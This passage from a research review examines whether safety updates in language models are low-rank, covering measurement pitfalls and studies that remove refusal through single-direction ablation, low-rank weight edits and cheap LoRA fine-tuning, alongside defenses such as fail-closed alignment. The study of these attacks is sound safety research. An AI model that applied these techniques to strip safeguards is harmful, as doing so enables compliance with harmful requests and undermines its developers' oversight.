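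If the training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, small changes can add up in that copy until they survive rounding. Without it, small changes are lost to rounding at every step. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored the weights only in bf16, between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed, and the measured updates were largely the result of rounding. Altaf therefore used 32-bit weights for the experiments in the paper.

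Even when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, a checkpoint rounded to bf16 can misrepresent what changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two versions during reinforcement learning. Almost all of the bf16 weights appeared unchanged between one synchronization and the next, mostly because rounding had hidden tiny changes that were visible in 32-bit precision.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the rule for deciding whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two bf16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near a weight of 0.001, neighboring bf16 values are closer together than that, so the rule can miss a real change. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a tolerance proportional to the weight, small enough that only identical stored values count as equal. By this stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent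 of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on the looser rule, although part of it may still come from rounding, since reinforcement learning tends to make smaller updates, which are more likely to be rounded away.

Rounding can also make the rank of an update look higher. The rounding errors resemble a weak noise matrix, which adds a little energy in every direction and so inflates the threshold count. To estimate this effect, Altaf simulated the rounding errors for several released models and counted how many directions of each update were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. For OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only 13 percent of the directions passed this test in the preference training stage and 3 percent in the reinforcement learning stage, although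 the threshold counts for both stages were above 90 percent of the maximum. The near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues found could be partly due to rounding, because they also came from bf16 checkpoints. Stable rank is less sensitive to rounding because it depends mainly on the strongest directions.

### Subtracting the wrong model

An update is the difference between two checkpoints, and it is easy to choose the wrong starting checkpoint. The supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B was trained from a late pretraining checkpoint that is available only in a separate branch of the release, not from the main pretrained release, which would be the obvious choice. Altaf found that the fine-tuned model's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the late checkpoint but 0.00 with the main release, no higher than for two unrelated models.

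The rank measures did not reveal the mistake. The stable rank was 7.7 percent of the maximum for the difference between the unrelated models, 8.0 percent for the real update, and 33.6 percent for the noise baseline. Anyone who relied on the comparison with noise would have mistaken the false update for a typical result of fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, which is very easy to compute, would have exposed the error.

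### Measuring the weights instead of the update

Some researchers compute the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after training, but this can miss the change completely. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and training turns them into (0, 3) and (1, 0). The singular values are 3 and 1 both before and after, so every measure in this section gives the same value for both matrices. But the input that the matrix used to triple now passes through at its original strength, and the other input is tripled.

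Something similar happens in real models. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared weights before and after post-training in 12 series of models. The singular values were almost identical at every stage, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999, even where behavior had changed a lot. They then removed the part of each update that rescales the existing singular directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the model's mathematics score, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, whose score dropped by 20.3 points.

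Weyl's inequality explains part of this stability. Adding ΔW to W changes each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. Post-training updates are usually small compared with the weights, so the large singular values of W barely change, whatever the update does.

In 2025 Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found that post-training hardly changes the entropy effective rank of W, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested this inference on Qwen3-0.6B by adding a random update of the same size as the real one. The entropy effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The real update, which turned the pretrained model into a working assistant, changed the rank by 0.13 percent. Since a useful update and a damaging one both left the rank almost unchanged,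 an unchanged rank can't show that an update is superficial.

### Ignoring the size of the update

Multiplying an update by a thousand leaves all five measures the same, because each depends only on the relative strengths of the update's directions. This makes them convenient for comparing the shapes of updates, but they don't show how far training moved the weights. Two updates could have the same stable rank even though one is barely detectable and the other has overwritten most of the original weights.

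Sizes do vary this much in practice. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, reports size separately from rank, as the ratio

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a matrix's energy. Altaf used the same ratio for language models. It was 0.3 percent for the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, about 8 percent for several instruction-tuned models, and 156 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extensive further training in mathematics. A comparison of safety and capability updates that reports only their ranks could therefore miss the most obvious difference between them.

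A threshold count does depend on the size of the update if the cutoff is a fixed number. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) counts singular values above 0.1, regardless of the largest one. By this measure, the worked example has a rank of 100, but the same update at a twentieth of the size has a rank of 1. Results from fixed and relative cutoffs are not comparable, even if both are called "threshold rank".

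### Averaging over matrices

A single figure for a model is usually an average over parts whose ranks differ widely. The attention mechanism in each layer moves information between tokens using query, key, value and output matrices. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the stable rank of the update averaged 9.7 percent of the maximum, but it was 3.2 percent in the query matrices and 25.1 percent in the value matrices.

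The changes to the query and value matrices had almost the same stable rank, about 29 and 32 respectively. But the maximum rank is 896 for a query matrix and only 128 for a value matrix, so as percentages of the maximum, the changes to the value matrices appear about eight times as spread out. Percentages make it possible to average over matrices of different shapes, but they can also create differences that absolute numbers do not show. Neither version is wrong, but a paper should say which one it uses.

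How much a given direction matters may also differ systematically between matrices. *LoRA-Lens* tracked what share of the rank limit in LoRA updates carries meaningful energy. Across five models, training reduced this share from 100 percent to between 43 and 83 percent, and the reduction was two to three times larger in the value matrices than in the query matrices. Even so, lowering the rank limit was safe for the query matrices and sometimes harmful for the value matrices. In three of the models, the model's predictions were roughly 30 to 350 times more sensitive to part of the value updates than to the corresponding part of the query updates.

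### One direction per matrix is not one direction in the model

Papers often call an update "rank 1" when it has rank 1 in every matrix that training changed. Such an update can still change the model along many internal directions, because each matrix can have its own input direction and output direction. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 attention and feed-forward matrices, and LoRA with r = 1 on all of them trains about 550,000 parameters. That is a small part of the model, but it allows many different changes in different layers, and later layers can build on changes in earlier ones.

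One way to describe the whole update is to arrange the 168 smaller updates as blocks along the diagonal of a single large matrix, with zeros elsewhere. If every block has rank 1, the large matrix has an exact rank of 168. Its stable rank must lie between 1 and 168, by a bound that Ipsen and Saibaba give for such matrices. It is 168 if all the blocks are equally strong and close to 1 if one block is much stronger than the rest. The average stable rank of the separate blocks would be 1 in both cases.

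Listing all the changes to a model's weights gives one vector in the space of all its parameters, so every finished update is a single direction in that space, even if it has full rank in every weight matrix. The calculation by Springer and colleagues about random changes to a model with n parameters uses directions in this larger space, so a rank of 10 in a weight matrix does not correspond to d = 10 in that calculation.

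## Why a low-rank update might be easy to undo

Researchers look at the rank of safety updates largely because of an argument that low-rank changes are easy to reverse. The argument has four steps:

1. Another update of rank k can exactly cancel an update of rank k.
2. The rank of an update therefore limits how complex a change has to be to undo what the update taught.
3. Ordinary further training can find such a change.
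4. A behavior that comes from a low-rank update is therefore shallow.

The claim about cancellation holds for every matrix. The other three claims depend on how the model uses the update, which rank does not measure.

### Cancelling an update

Suppose training changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, where ΔW has rank k. Adding −ΔW, which also has rank k, restores W exactly. No change of lower rank can do this, because −ΔW is the only matrix that can be added to W + ΔW to give W.

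A smaller change can still cancel part of the update. The Eckart–Young theorem, which identifies the best low-rank approximation of a matrix, also identifies the best partial cancellation. Among all changes of rank at most j, the one that leaves the least energy subtracts the j strongest pieces. What remains has an energy of

σⱼ₊₁² + σⱼ₊₂² + … + σₖ²,

and its strongest direction has a strength of σⱼ₊₁.

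The 90% energy rank of an update is the smallest rank of a change that can cancel 90 percent of its energy. In the earlier example of one strong direction and ninety-nine weak ones, that rank is 81, although a rank-1 change can cancel about half of the energy. Stable rank also sets a minimum on the rank needed. If an update has a stable rank of 40, no direction holds more than a fortieth of its energy, so cancelling half of the energy takes at least 20 directions.

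Exact cancellation is of little use to an attacker, though. Computing −ΔW requires the original weights, and anyone who has those can run the original model. Cancellation also removes everything else the same training taught, such as how to follow instructions. A useful attack removes refusal and keeps the rest, and the Eckart–Young theorem does not determine how large a change that requires.

### An upper limit but no lower limit

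Undoing a behavior never requires a change of higher rank than the exact rank of the update that taught it. If LoRA with r = 1 taught a model to refuse, a rank-1 change to each matrix is always enough to reverse it. But full fine-tuning almost always produces an update of maximum rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is then 4,096, which no change to the matrix could exceed anyway. A low stable rank does not lower this limit, because cancelling only the strongest directions leaves weaker ones that may be enough to sustain the behavior.

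There is no corresponding lower limit, because undoing a behavior does not require cancelling the update. In GPT-2, DPO changed weights in every layer, yet rescaling seven keys brought the toxicity back. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 ordinary instructions, after which it complied with 94 percent of harmful requests. When they repeated the training with about two-thirds of the weights frozen, those most relevant to safety, it still complied with 89 percent. The changes safety training had made to the frozen weights were still there, so fine-tuning had not cancelled them. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the old mechanism. With only ten examples, however, freezing lowered compliance from 53 to 23 percent. *Harmfulness Remains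 Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model may still recognize harm after it stops refusing, another sign that fine-tuning does not simply cancel safety training.

Some measures of rank can rise without making an update harder to undo. For example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 to every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 rank-1 update with a strength of 10 raises the exact rank from 1 to 4,096 and the entropy effective rank from 1 to about 140. The stable rank stays at 1.00, and the noise holds only 0.04 percent of the energy. The noise is slightly smaller than the change that bf16 rounding erases from a weight of 0.02, so it should make no noticeable difference to the model's answers. Exact cancellation now requires 4,096 directions, but subtracting the original rank-1 update still removes the behavior just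 as well and leaves only the noise.

### Equal rank, opposite robustness

Two updates can have identical singular values even though one behavior is far harder to undo than the other. Suppose a safety update has ten equally strong directions, and a harmful request produces a signal along each of them. The update's rank is 10 by nearly every measure. An attacker has to block all ten signals if any one of them is enough to trigger refusal, but only one if the model refuses only when all ten are present.

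More generally, suppose the model refuses when at least m of k signals are present. Keeping m directions is then enough to retain refusal, and blocking k − m + 1 is enough to undo it.

| Signals needed for refusal | Directions sufficient to retain it | Directions sufficient to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

In this toy model, as the rank sufficient to retain refusal falls, the rank sufficient to undo it rises. Refusal can therefore be robust even when the single strongest direction of an update is enough to reproduce it. If every other direction would also be enough on its own, refusal is as robust as an update of that rank can make it.

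The toy model assumes that the signals stay separate and that the attacker can only block them individually. If a language model instead merges all ten into one signal that determines whether it refuses, the attacker only has to block a single direction, even if any of the ten could have triggered refusal. A bottleneck like this would make refusal easy to remove however high the rank of the safety update was.

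### Small changes that remove refusal

Real models seem to have such a bottleneck. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the internal state that controls refusal. Removing it led the models to comply with harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones, as when one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

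The removal is equivalent to a permanent rank-1 change in each matrix that writes to the internal state. The change is small even for rank 1 because every matrix has the same output direction. Three altered Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of 159 harmful requests. The altered Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 80 percent without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but with only 23 percent with Meta's default prompt, which includes safety guidelines. How much refusal the same low-rank change removes can therefore depend on the system prompt.

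Wei and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat with changes of rank below 100 in matrices whose maximum rank is 4,096. One of these changes, of rank at most six, raised compliance from zero to 71 percent under normal use and to 97 percent with adversarial suffixes. The model's average accuracy on six standard tests stayed at 58 percent. The researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may have been useless or harmless.

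These experiments measured what rank of edit is enough to undo refusal, not the rank of the training update. Arditi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues edited finished chat models, and their edits did not depend on how those models differed from their pretrained versions. If the safety updates had full exact rank, as is likely after extensive post-training, the results show that a very small change can undo a high-rank update. The two ranks are easy to confuse. Perin and colleagues, for example, cite both studies as inspiration for their hypothesis that low-rank parts of the weights are responsible for how robust safety is, though they also test it separately.

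### Several directions that fail together

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal and whose positive mixtures all control it too. They found sets of up to five directions in all the models they tested, and larger models seemed to support more.

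Removing any single direction from such a set was enough to weaken refusal, so the additional directions did not make it redundant. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because removing one early in the network could weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for independent directions, which do not affect each other in this way, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, removing more of these independent directions at once broke refusal more often, with little further gain after the fourth. Refusal in this model seems to lie between the extremes of the toy case, with each direction contributing part of the effect.

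Different types of refusal also have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven types, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions, and to do things the model can't do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and removing most of them, each on its own, eliminated less than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set. But removing one direction computed from all eleven types eliminated 70 to 87 percent, depending on the model. The types evidently share a large common component, so removing a single direction can undo much of even a varied behavior.

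Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, come close to building both versions of the toy case. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse in ten rounds. In each round they identified a new refusal direction and blocked it during training, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. In one version they also kept all the earlier directions blocked, while in the other they blocked only the latest, so the model could go back to using the earlier ones. Both versions ended up with several directions that could each trigger refusal alone. But when they removed all ten directions, the attack success rate was 1 percent in the first version and 97 percent in the second.

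Both models had the same number of directions, so counting them would not have predicted which was robust. The robust model may not rely on ten redundant directions, since the last five were barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a direction does not capture. They also found that LoRA with r = 128 protected two models about as well as full fine-tuning, so an update of limited rank can make refusal redundant. The protection was against jailbreak prompts and the removal of directions, and it may not extend to further training.

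Models can also have some redundancy that nobody trained into them. Joad and colleagues report that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses the features that normally produce refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identified small sets of components that reproduced most of the effect of a refusal direction in four models. In two of those models, the remaining components could also produce some of the effect on their own. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods each selected one percent of the weights to edit. The two selections overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet editing either one was enough to install refusal. If many different changes can produce the behavior, no single part of an update is likely to be indispensable, but an attacker may still find a mechanism they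 all share.

### Why refusal might have so few directions

Repetitive training data may be part of the reason. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, considers a matrix with one row for each training refusal and one column for each possible token, with a 1 marking the token that opens the refusal and zeros elsewhere. With N refusals, the energy of this matrix is N, and its largest squared singular value is the number of refusals that share the most common opening. Its stable rank is therefore

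1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening).

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if there are sixteen equally common openings. The training signal for the first token depends on this matrix, so repetitive openings should push the model's internal states in fewer directions.

To test this, Labunets trained a version of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Labunets compared the models at the earliest checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions, so that they started from similar refusal rates. More varied openings gave the changes in the internal states a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusal by less.

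This is the most direct evidence here that higher rank can protect a behavior. But the experiment concerned the rank of the model's internal states, not of the weight update, and used one small model. Removing one direction is also bound to have less effect on a behavior spread over several, and Labunets did not test an attack that removes several at once.

Jailbreaks could succeed even if refusal were spread over many directions. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) study small changes to a harmful input that preserve its meaning but move the model from refusing toward answering. They prove that, under certain assumptions, making the model robust to all such changes conflicts with preserving the computations it needs for harmless requests. Their theory is about inputs rather than weights and does not depend on the rank of the safety update.

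### Whether training finds the change

There may be a small change that undoes refusal, but training might never find it. Even a rank-1 change to a large matrix involves thousands of numbers, and nearly all choices of those numbers would leave refusal intact.

An update that undoes refusal is easy to find by training a model specifically to stop refusing. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this with a single GPU and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 percent of the requests in two sets of harmful requests, and it kept its performance on two general benchmarks. Because they used LoRA, the update that undid refusal had limited rank in every matrix. This result is not evidence about the rank of the update that Meta had used to teach the model to refuse.

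The argument is harder to apply to fine-tuning on harmless data, because the data contains no examples of complying with harmful requests, and random changes to the weights would almost entirely miss the few directions that matter. Perin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning counteracts the strongest directions of the safety update, but the update's low rank alone would not explain why harmless data should have this effect.

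### From easy to undo to shallow

If a behavior is shallow whenever a low-rank change can reverse it, then the removal of refusal is shallow too. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to strengthen refusal with a rank-1 change to each matrix that writes to the internal state. In Yi-6B-Chat, an open model, this raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 81.3 to 99.5 percent, while compliance with harmless requests fell by less than two percentage points. The paper reports that the method also restores refusal in "uncensored" models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. A low-rank change can therefore turn refusal on as well as off, which suggests that refusal in these models is easy to change in either direction, whatever the rank of the training that set it.

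Skills may be just as vulnerable to small changes. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most safety-relevant direction from each matrix, without sparing directions that other abilities need, average accuracy on the six tests fell from 58 to 38 percent. Random guessing would score about the same, because three of the tests offer two options and the others usually offer four. A rank-1 change to each matrix therefore removed most of the measured ability, but nobody would conclude from this that the model had learned language only superficially.

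Destroying all of a model's abilities is easier than removing one, so this is not a fair comparison with refusal. A fair comparison would use the smallest change that removes one skill, such as arithmetic, and leaves everything else intact. If that change also needed only one direction per matrix, the low rank of the change that removes refusal could not explain why safety is more fragile than skill.

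## Whether safety updates have a lower rank than capability updates

Low rank can explain why safety is easier to remove than skill only if capability updates have a higher rank. The cleanest test would compare matched training runs, one in refusal and one in a skill such as mathematics, but no such experiment seems to have been published. The closest one compared general instruction and preference training with training on ordinary text and code, and it showed no consistent difference in rank.

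### Matched training runs

Altaf fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of data: 10,000 instructions with answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a widely used public collection; Wikipedia articles; Python code; and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. Altaf trained all the attention and feed-forward weights. For each model, every run used the same optimizer settings and the same amount of text, between 5 and 6 million tokens over three passes. Altaf also trained Qwen on preferences, with a control in which half of the preferences were reversed. The table gives the stable rank of each update as a percentage of the maximum rank.

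| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Python code | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Preferences | 5.3 | not run |
| Half-reversed preferences | 5.5 | not run |
| Pretrained weights, for comparison | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 43.6 | 35.4 |

The instruction updates have a stable rank 4.5 times lower than the noise baseline in Qwen and 14 times lower in SmolLM2. In Qwen, this low rank isn't specific to instructions. The stable ranks from the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs are within half a percentage point of each other, and the differences are too small to distinguish from zero given how much the layers vary. The other measures show the same pattern. For example, the entropy effective rank is between 81 and 82 percent of the maximum for all three.

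In SmolLM2, the stable rank of the update depended on the training data. It was 2.0% for Wikipedia, 2.5% for instructions and 3.4% for code. Repeating the runs with new random seeds and new samples of data changed the stable rank by no more than 0.03 percentage points, so the differences are too large to be explained by that variation. The instruction update had a stable rank about a quarter lower than the code update, as the low-rank explanation predicts. But the Wikipedia update's was lower still, even though Wikipedia articles contain no alignment training.

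The code and instruction runs also differ in their number of training steps. Python files are long, so the same number of tokens took only about 700 steps, compared with about 1,840 for instructions. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, using more than twice as many tokens, the stable rank of the code update rose to 11.4 percent in Qwen and 4.2 percent in SmolLM2, higher than that of the instruction update in both models. Wikipedia is the better control because it roughly matches the instruction run in both tokens and steps.

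The scrambled text gave the lowest stable rank, although it can teach a model little beyond how common each word is. A single direction held 9 percent of the update's energy in Qwen and 21 percent in SmolLM2, about twice as much as for instructions. Altaf tested whether the update mainly made common words more likely. Its strongest directions lined up with word frequency in the later layers, but so did those of the instruction and code updates, so this can't explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a low stable rank doesn't reliably show that training taught the model something small and well targeted.

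### Preference training

For the preference runs, Altaf started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and applied DPO to 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The update had a stable rank of 5.3 percent, little more than half that of the instruction update. Preference training may be especially low-rank, but the difference could also come from the DPO run's settings and size, since it was shorter, used a quarter of the learning rate, and produced an update only about an eighth as large.

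Altaf's control shows that the low rank came almost entirely from the way DPO changes the weights, whether or not the model learns the preferences. The control used the same prompts and answers, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that on average there was no preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model favored the better answer 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent in a repeat run, while the control was at chance with 51 percent. Yet the control's update was the same size, and its stable rank was 5.5 percent. The properly trained model learned the preferences fairly weakly, though, and stronger training might have a clearer effect on the rank.

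*Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B* (Basu, 2026) used data closer to safety training. Basu trained four Pythia models, using LoRA with r = 128, on 2,000 examples from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The updates had an average stable rank of about 3.6, which changed little as model size increased from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The stable rank was similarly low when Basu trained on the preferred answers alone, as ordinary text. This agrees with Altaf's finding that the low rank does not come from learning a preference.

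Basu's value of 128 for a random update is too high a baseline for the figure of 3.6, because the product of two random matrices is stronger in some directions than in others. With r = 128, the product's stable rank is about 40 for a 512 by 512 matrix, the size of a square attention matrix in the smallest Pythia model, and about 70 for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix in the largest. The trained updates are still far below these values. It isn't clear whether they would have stayed that low, because the training loss was still falling when the runs stopped after 800 steps.

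### Similar shapes, different directions

Two updates with the same stable rank may change a model in very different ways. Altaf checked this by treating each update as a vector and computing the cosine similarity between pairs. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.19 between two instruction runs with different seeds, but only 0.006 between instruction and Wikipedia runs and 0.003 between instruction and code runs. The training data evidently had a large effect on the direction of the update, but hardly any on its stable rank.

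The preferences also affected the directions of the updates. The two proper DPO runs had a similarity of 0.084, while the repeat run and the control had a similarity of 0.001. The proper runs shared 16 percent of their training pairs, which may explain some of their similarity. Still, a researcher who compared only the ranks would have concluded that training on real preferences and training on meaningless ones changed the model in the same way.

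*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) offers a possible reason why different kinds of training produce updates of similar shape. Each token adds a rank-1 term to a matrix's gradient. This term is the product of the internal state that enters the matrix and the error signal that comes back from later layers. The training objective affects the error signal, but the internal state depends only on the model and the text. Internal states vary much more along some directions than others, so updates tend to concentrate along those directions whatever the objective is.

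To test this, Ruscio and Thompson trained copies of Pythia-410M from one checkpoint on plain text, on instructions and with DPO, using the same optimizer and number of steps. They measured how much of the energy of each update to the query and key matrices lay in the 50 input directions, out of 1,024, along which the internal state varies most. A random update would put about 5 percent there. Plain-text training put about 34 percent there, while the two kinds of alignment training put about 17 percent (instructions) and 18 percent (DPO). This supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism determines the rank, because the test measured the direction of the updates and not their rank.

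The shape of an update may still contain information about the training that produced it. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses several features of LoRA updates, including stable rank, to tell training objectives apart.

### Released models

Developers train the models they release for much longer than Altaf trained these two, so Altaf also measured thirteen official pairs of checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The stable rank of every update was below the noise baseline, by a factor of 1.6 to 27. For the seven pairs that compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, the stable rank was 3.9 to 28.0 percent of the maximum.

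Three of the other pairs involve specialist models for code or mathematics, which can be compared with instruction-tuned models from the same starting point.

| Starting model | Trained version | Stable rank (% of maximum) | Size relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instruct | 28.0 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coder | 19.4 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 5.1 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Coder | 19.1 | 92% |
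| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Math | 20.0 | 156% |

The larger models fit the low-rank explanation well, since their code and mathematics updates have almost four times the stable rank of the instruction update. In the smaller models, the instruction update has the higher stable rank. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the code and mathematics updates are 11 to 130 times as large as the instruction updates, relative to the weights, which probably reflects much more training.

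Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from the three post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The stable rank was 8.0 percent for supervised fine-tuning, 1.2 percent for DPO and 1.3 percent for reinforcement learning. These figures also appear to support the low-rank explanation, but rounding could account for most of the directions in the last two updates. The stored checkpoints show no change in 39 percent of the weights for DPO and 52 percent for reinforcement learning.

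Qi and colleagues' *GRRR* lists stable ranks for 42 updates across many more released models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some updates overlap because the paper counts the same training both stage by stage and in total. The table groups the separate stages by what the paper says each was meant to teach. The stable ranks here are absolute numbers. For comparison, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of noise would have a stable rank of about 1,024.

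| Stage and purpose | Updates | Stable rank | Size relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, general instructions | 3 | 20–156 | 1.9–7.3% |
| Supervised, mathematics | 3 | 11–64 | 0.6–3.0% |
| Supervised, reasoning | 4 | 82–382 | 19–29% |
| Later stages, general instructions | 4 | 20–27 | 0.1–0.7% |
| Later stages, mathematics and reasoning | 8 | 11–89 | 0.03–0.5% |

General instruction training does not have a lower rank than training in mathematics. The reasoning models have higher ranks, but their updates are also much larger. Across the ten supervised updates, size and stable rank have a Spearman correlation of about 0.82, so the amount of training could explain most of the difference. Altaf's longer code runs support this explanation, since more training on the same kind of data raised the stable rank. In the later stages of preference training or reinforcement learning,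 the median stable rank is about 21 for both purposes.

The table omits an eleventh supervised model because its starting checkpoint is doubtful. Qi and colleagues list the pretrained model as Qwen3-14B, but that is the name of the post-trained release, and the pretrained one is Qwen3-14B-Base. They found that a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update from this starting point were almost identical in size (8.4 and 8.25 percent of the size of the weights) and in stable rank (197 and 202). They infer that data and computing power matter more than the training algorithm. But most of the other reinforcement learning updates are no larger than half a percent. If both models started from the Base version, the two measured updates would consist mostly of Qwen's post-training, which would explain why they look alike. Altaf measured that post-training at 8.4 percent of the weights in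 the 8-billion-parameter version.

Comparing a finished chat model with its pretrained version is also a poor way to study a late training stage. Qi and colleagues found that the later stages changed the weights only 0.4 to 17 percent as much as supervised fine-tuning did. In OLMo 2 7B, the update from supervised fine-tuning had a stable rank of 156.4, and the update from all post-training had a stable rank of 157.0, although the later stages alone had a stable rank of about 22. If a developer adds safety training in a small late stage, researchers will learn almost nothing about it from the rank of the total update.

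The training method could also confound the comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues found about the same near-full ranks for preference training as for reinforcement learning in mathematics, but a count of directions could hardly have shown a difference. The method does affect the share of weights left unchanged, which is far smaller after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training or reinforcement learning.

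Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on answers similar to those the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning on selected answers of this kind also produced sparse updates. To check whether the unchanged weights mattered, they repeated one DPO run and one reinforcement learning run with those weights frozen. The new models matched the originals to within 0.0001 in every weight and had slightly higher average scores. If a developer teaches refusal with human-written answers and mathematics with the model's own answers, the two updates may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

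### The dispute over Timber

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Timber* that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, this rank was about 85 percent of the maximum both before and after post-training. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions the weights use.

A lower effective rank wouldn't show that safety is less deeply instilled, because effective rank contains no information about the directions of an update. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) reports that post-training multiplies a matrix's main singular values by nearly the same factor and rotates its input and output directions together. Both changes, however large, leave the matrix's effective rank about the same. The paper also reports that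 the rotations were essential, since performance collapsed when the input and output rotations no longer matched.

Directions also determined the outcome in Altaf's random-update test, in which noise ruined Qwen3-0.6B's ability to do mathematics but left the effective rank of its weights almost unchanged. In one version, the random update had the same singular values as the real one and differed only in its directions, so every measure of rank was identical for the two. The real update produced a working assistant, but the random one produced a model that solved 5.8 percent of the problems. Some answers failed because they ran past the length limit, but even among completed answers only 7 to 8 percent were correct.

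The effective rank of the weights is somewhat sensitive to post-training. Across seven pairs of models, random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as real updates of the same size. Post-training updates therefore have some structure that random updates lack, but this structure is visible only when the two are compared, and it doesn't show whether the change is deep or superficial.

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. They computed the effective rank of each update, kept that many of its strongest directions, and weakened the rest. They wanted to move the model slightly back toward its pretrained version so that its answers would be more varied. They report average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points across seven models. For Qwen3-0.6B, most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7 to 28.8 percent.

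Altaf could not reproduce this gain. The edit leaves 98.9 percent of the update's energy unchanged in Qwen3-0.6B, so there is little reason to expect a large effect. It had no detectable effect on accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by less than one point. Altaf used different prompts and a shorter limit on answers, and the uncertainty of about three points allows for a small gain. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.3 to 65.8 percent, more than any edit based on rank did, although it seemed to reduce accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The effective-rank cutoff evidently did not identify a part of the update especially worth weakening.

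### Training on refusals

Altaf's matched runs are the best evidence against a general link between alignment and low rank, but they do not show whether refusal training produces lower-rank updates than capability training. Both models were small, and the training data was about giving helpful answers. Refusals are more repetitive than helpful answers, which could lower the rank of the update, as it lowered the rank of the changes in internal states that Labunets measured.

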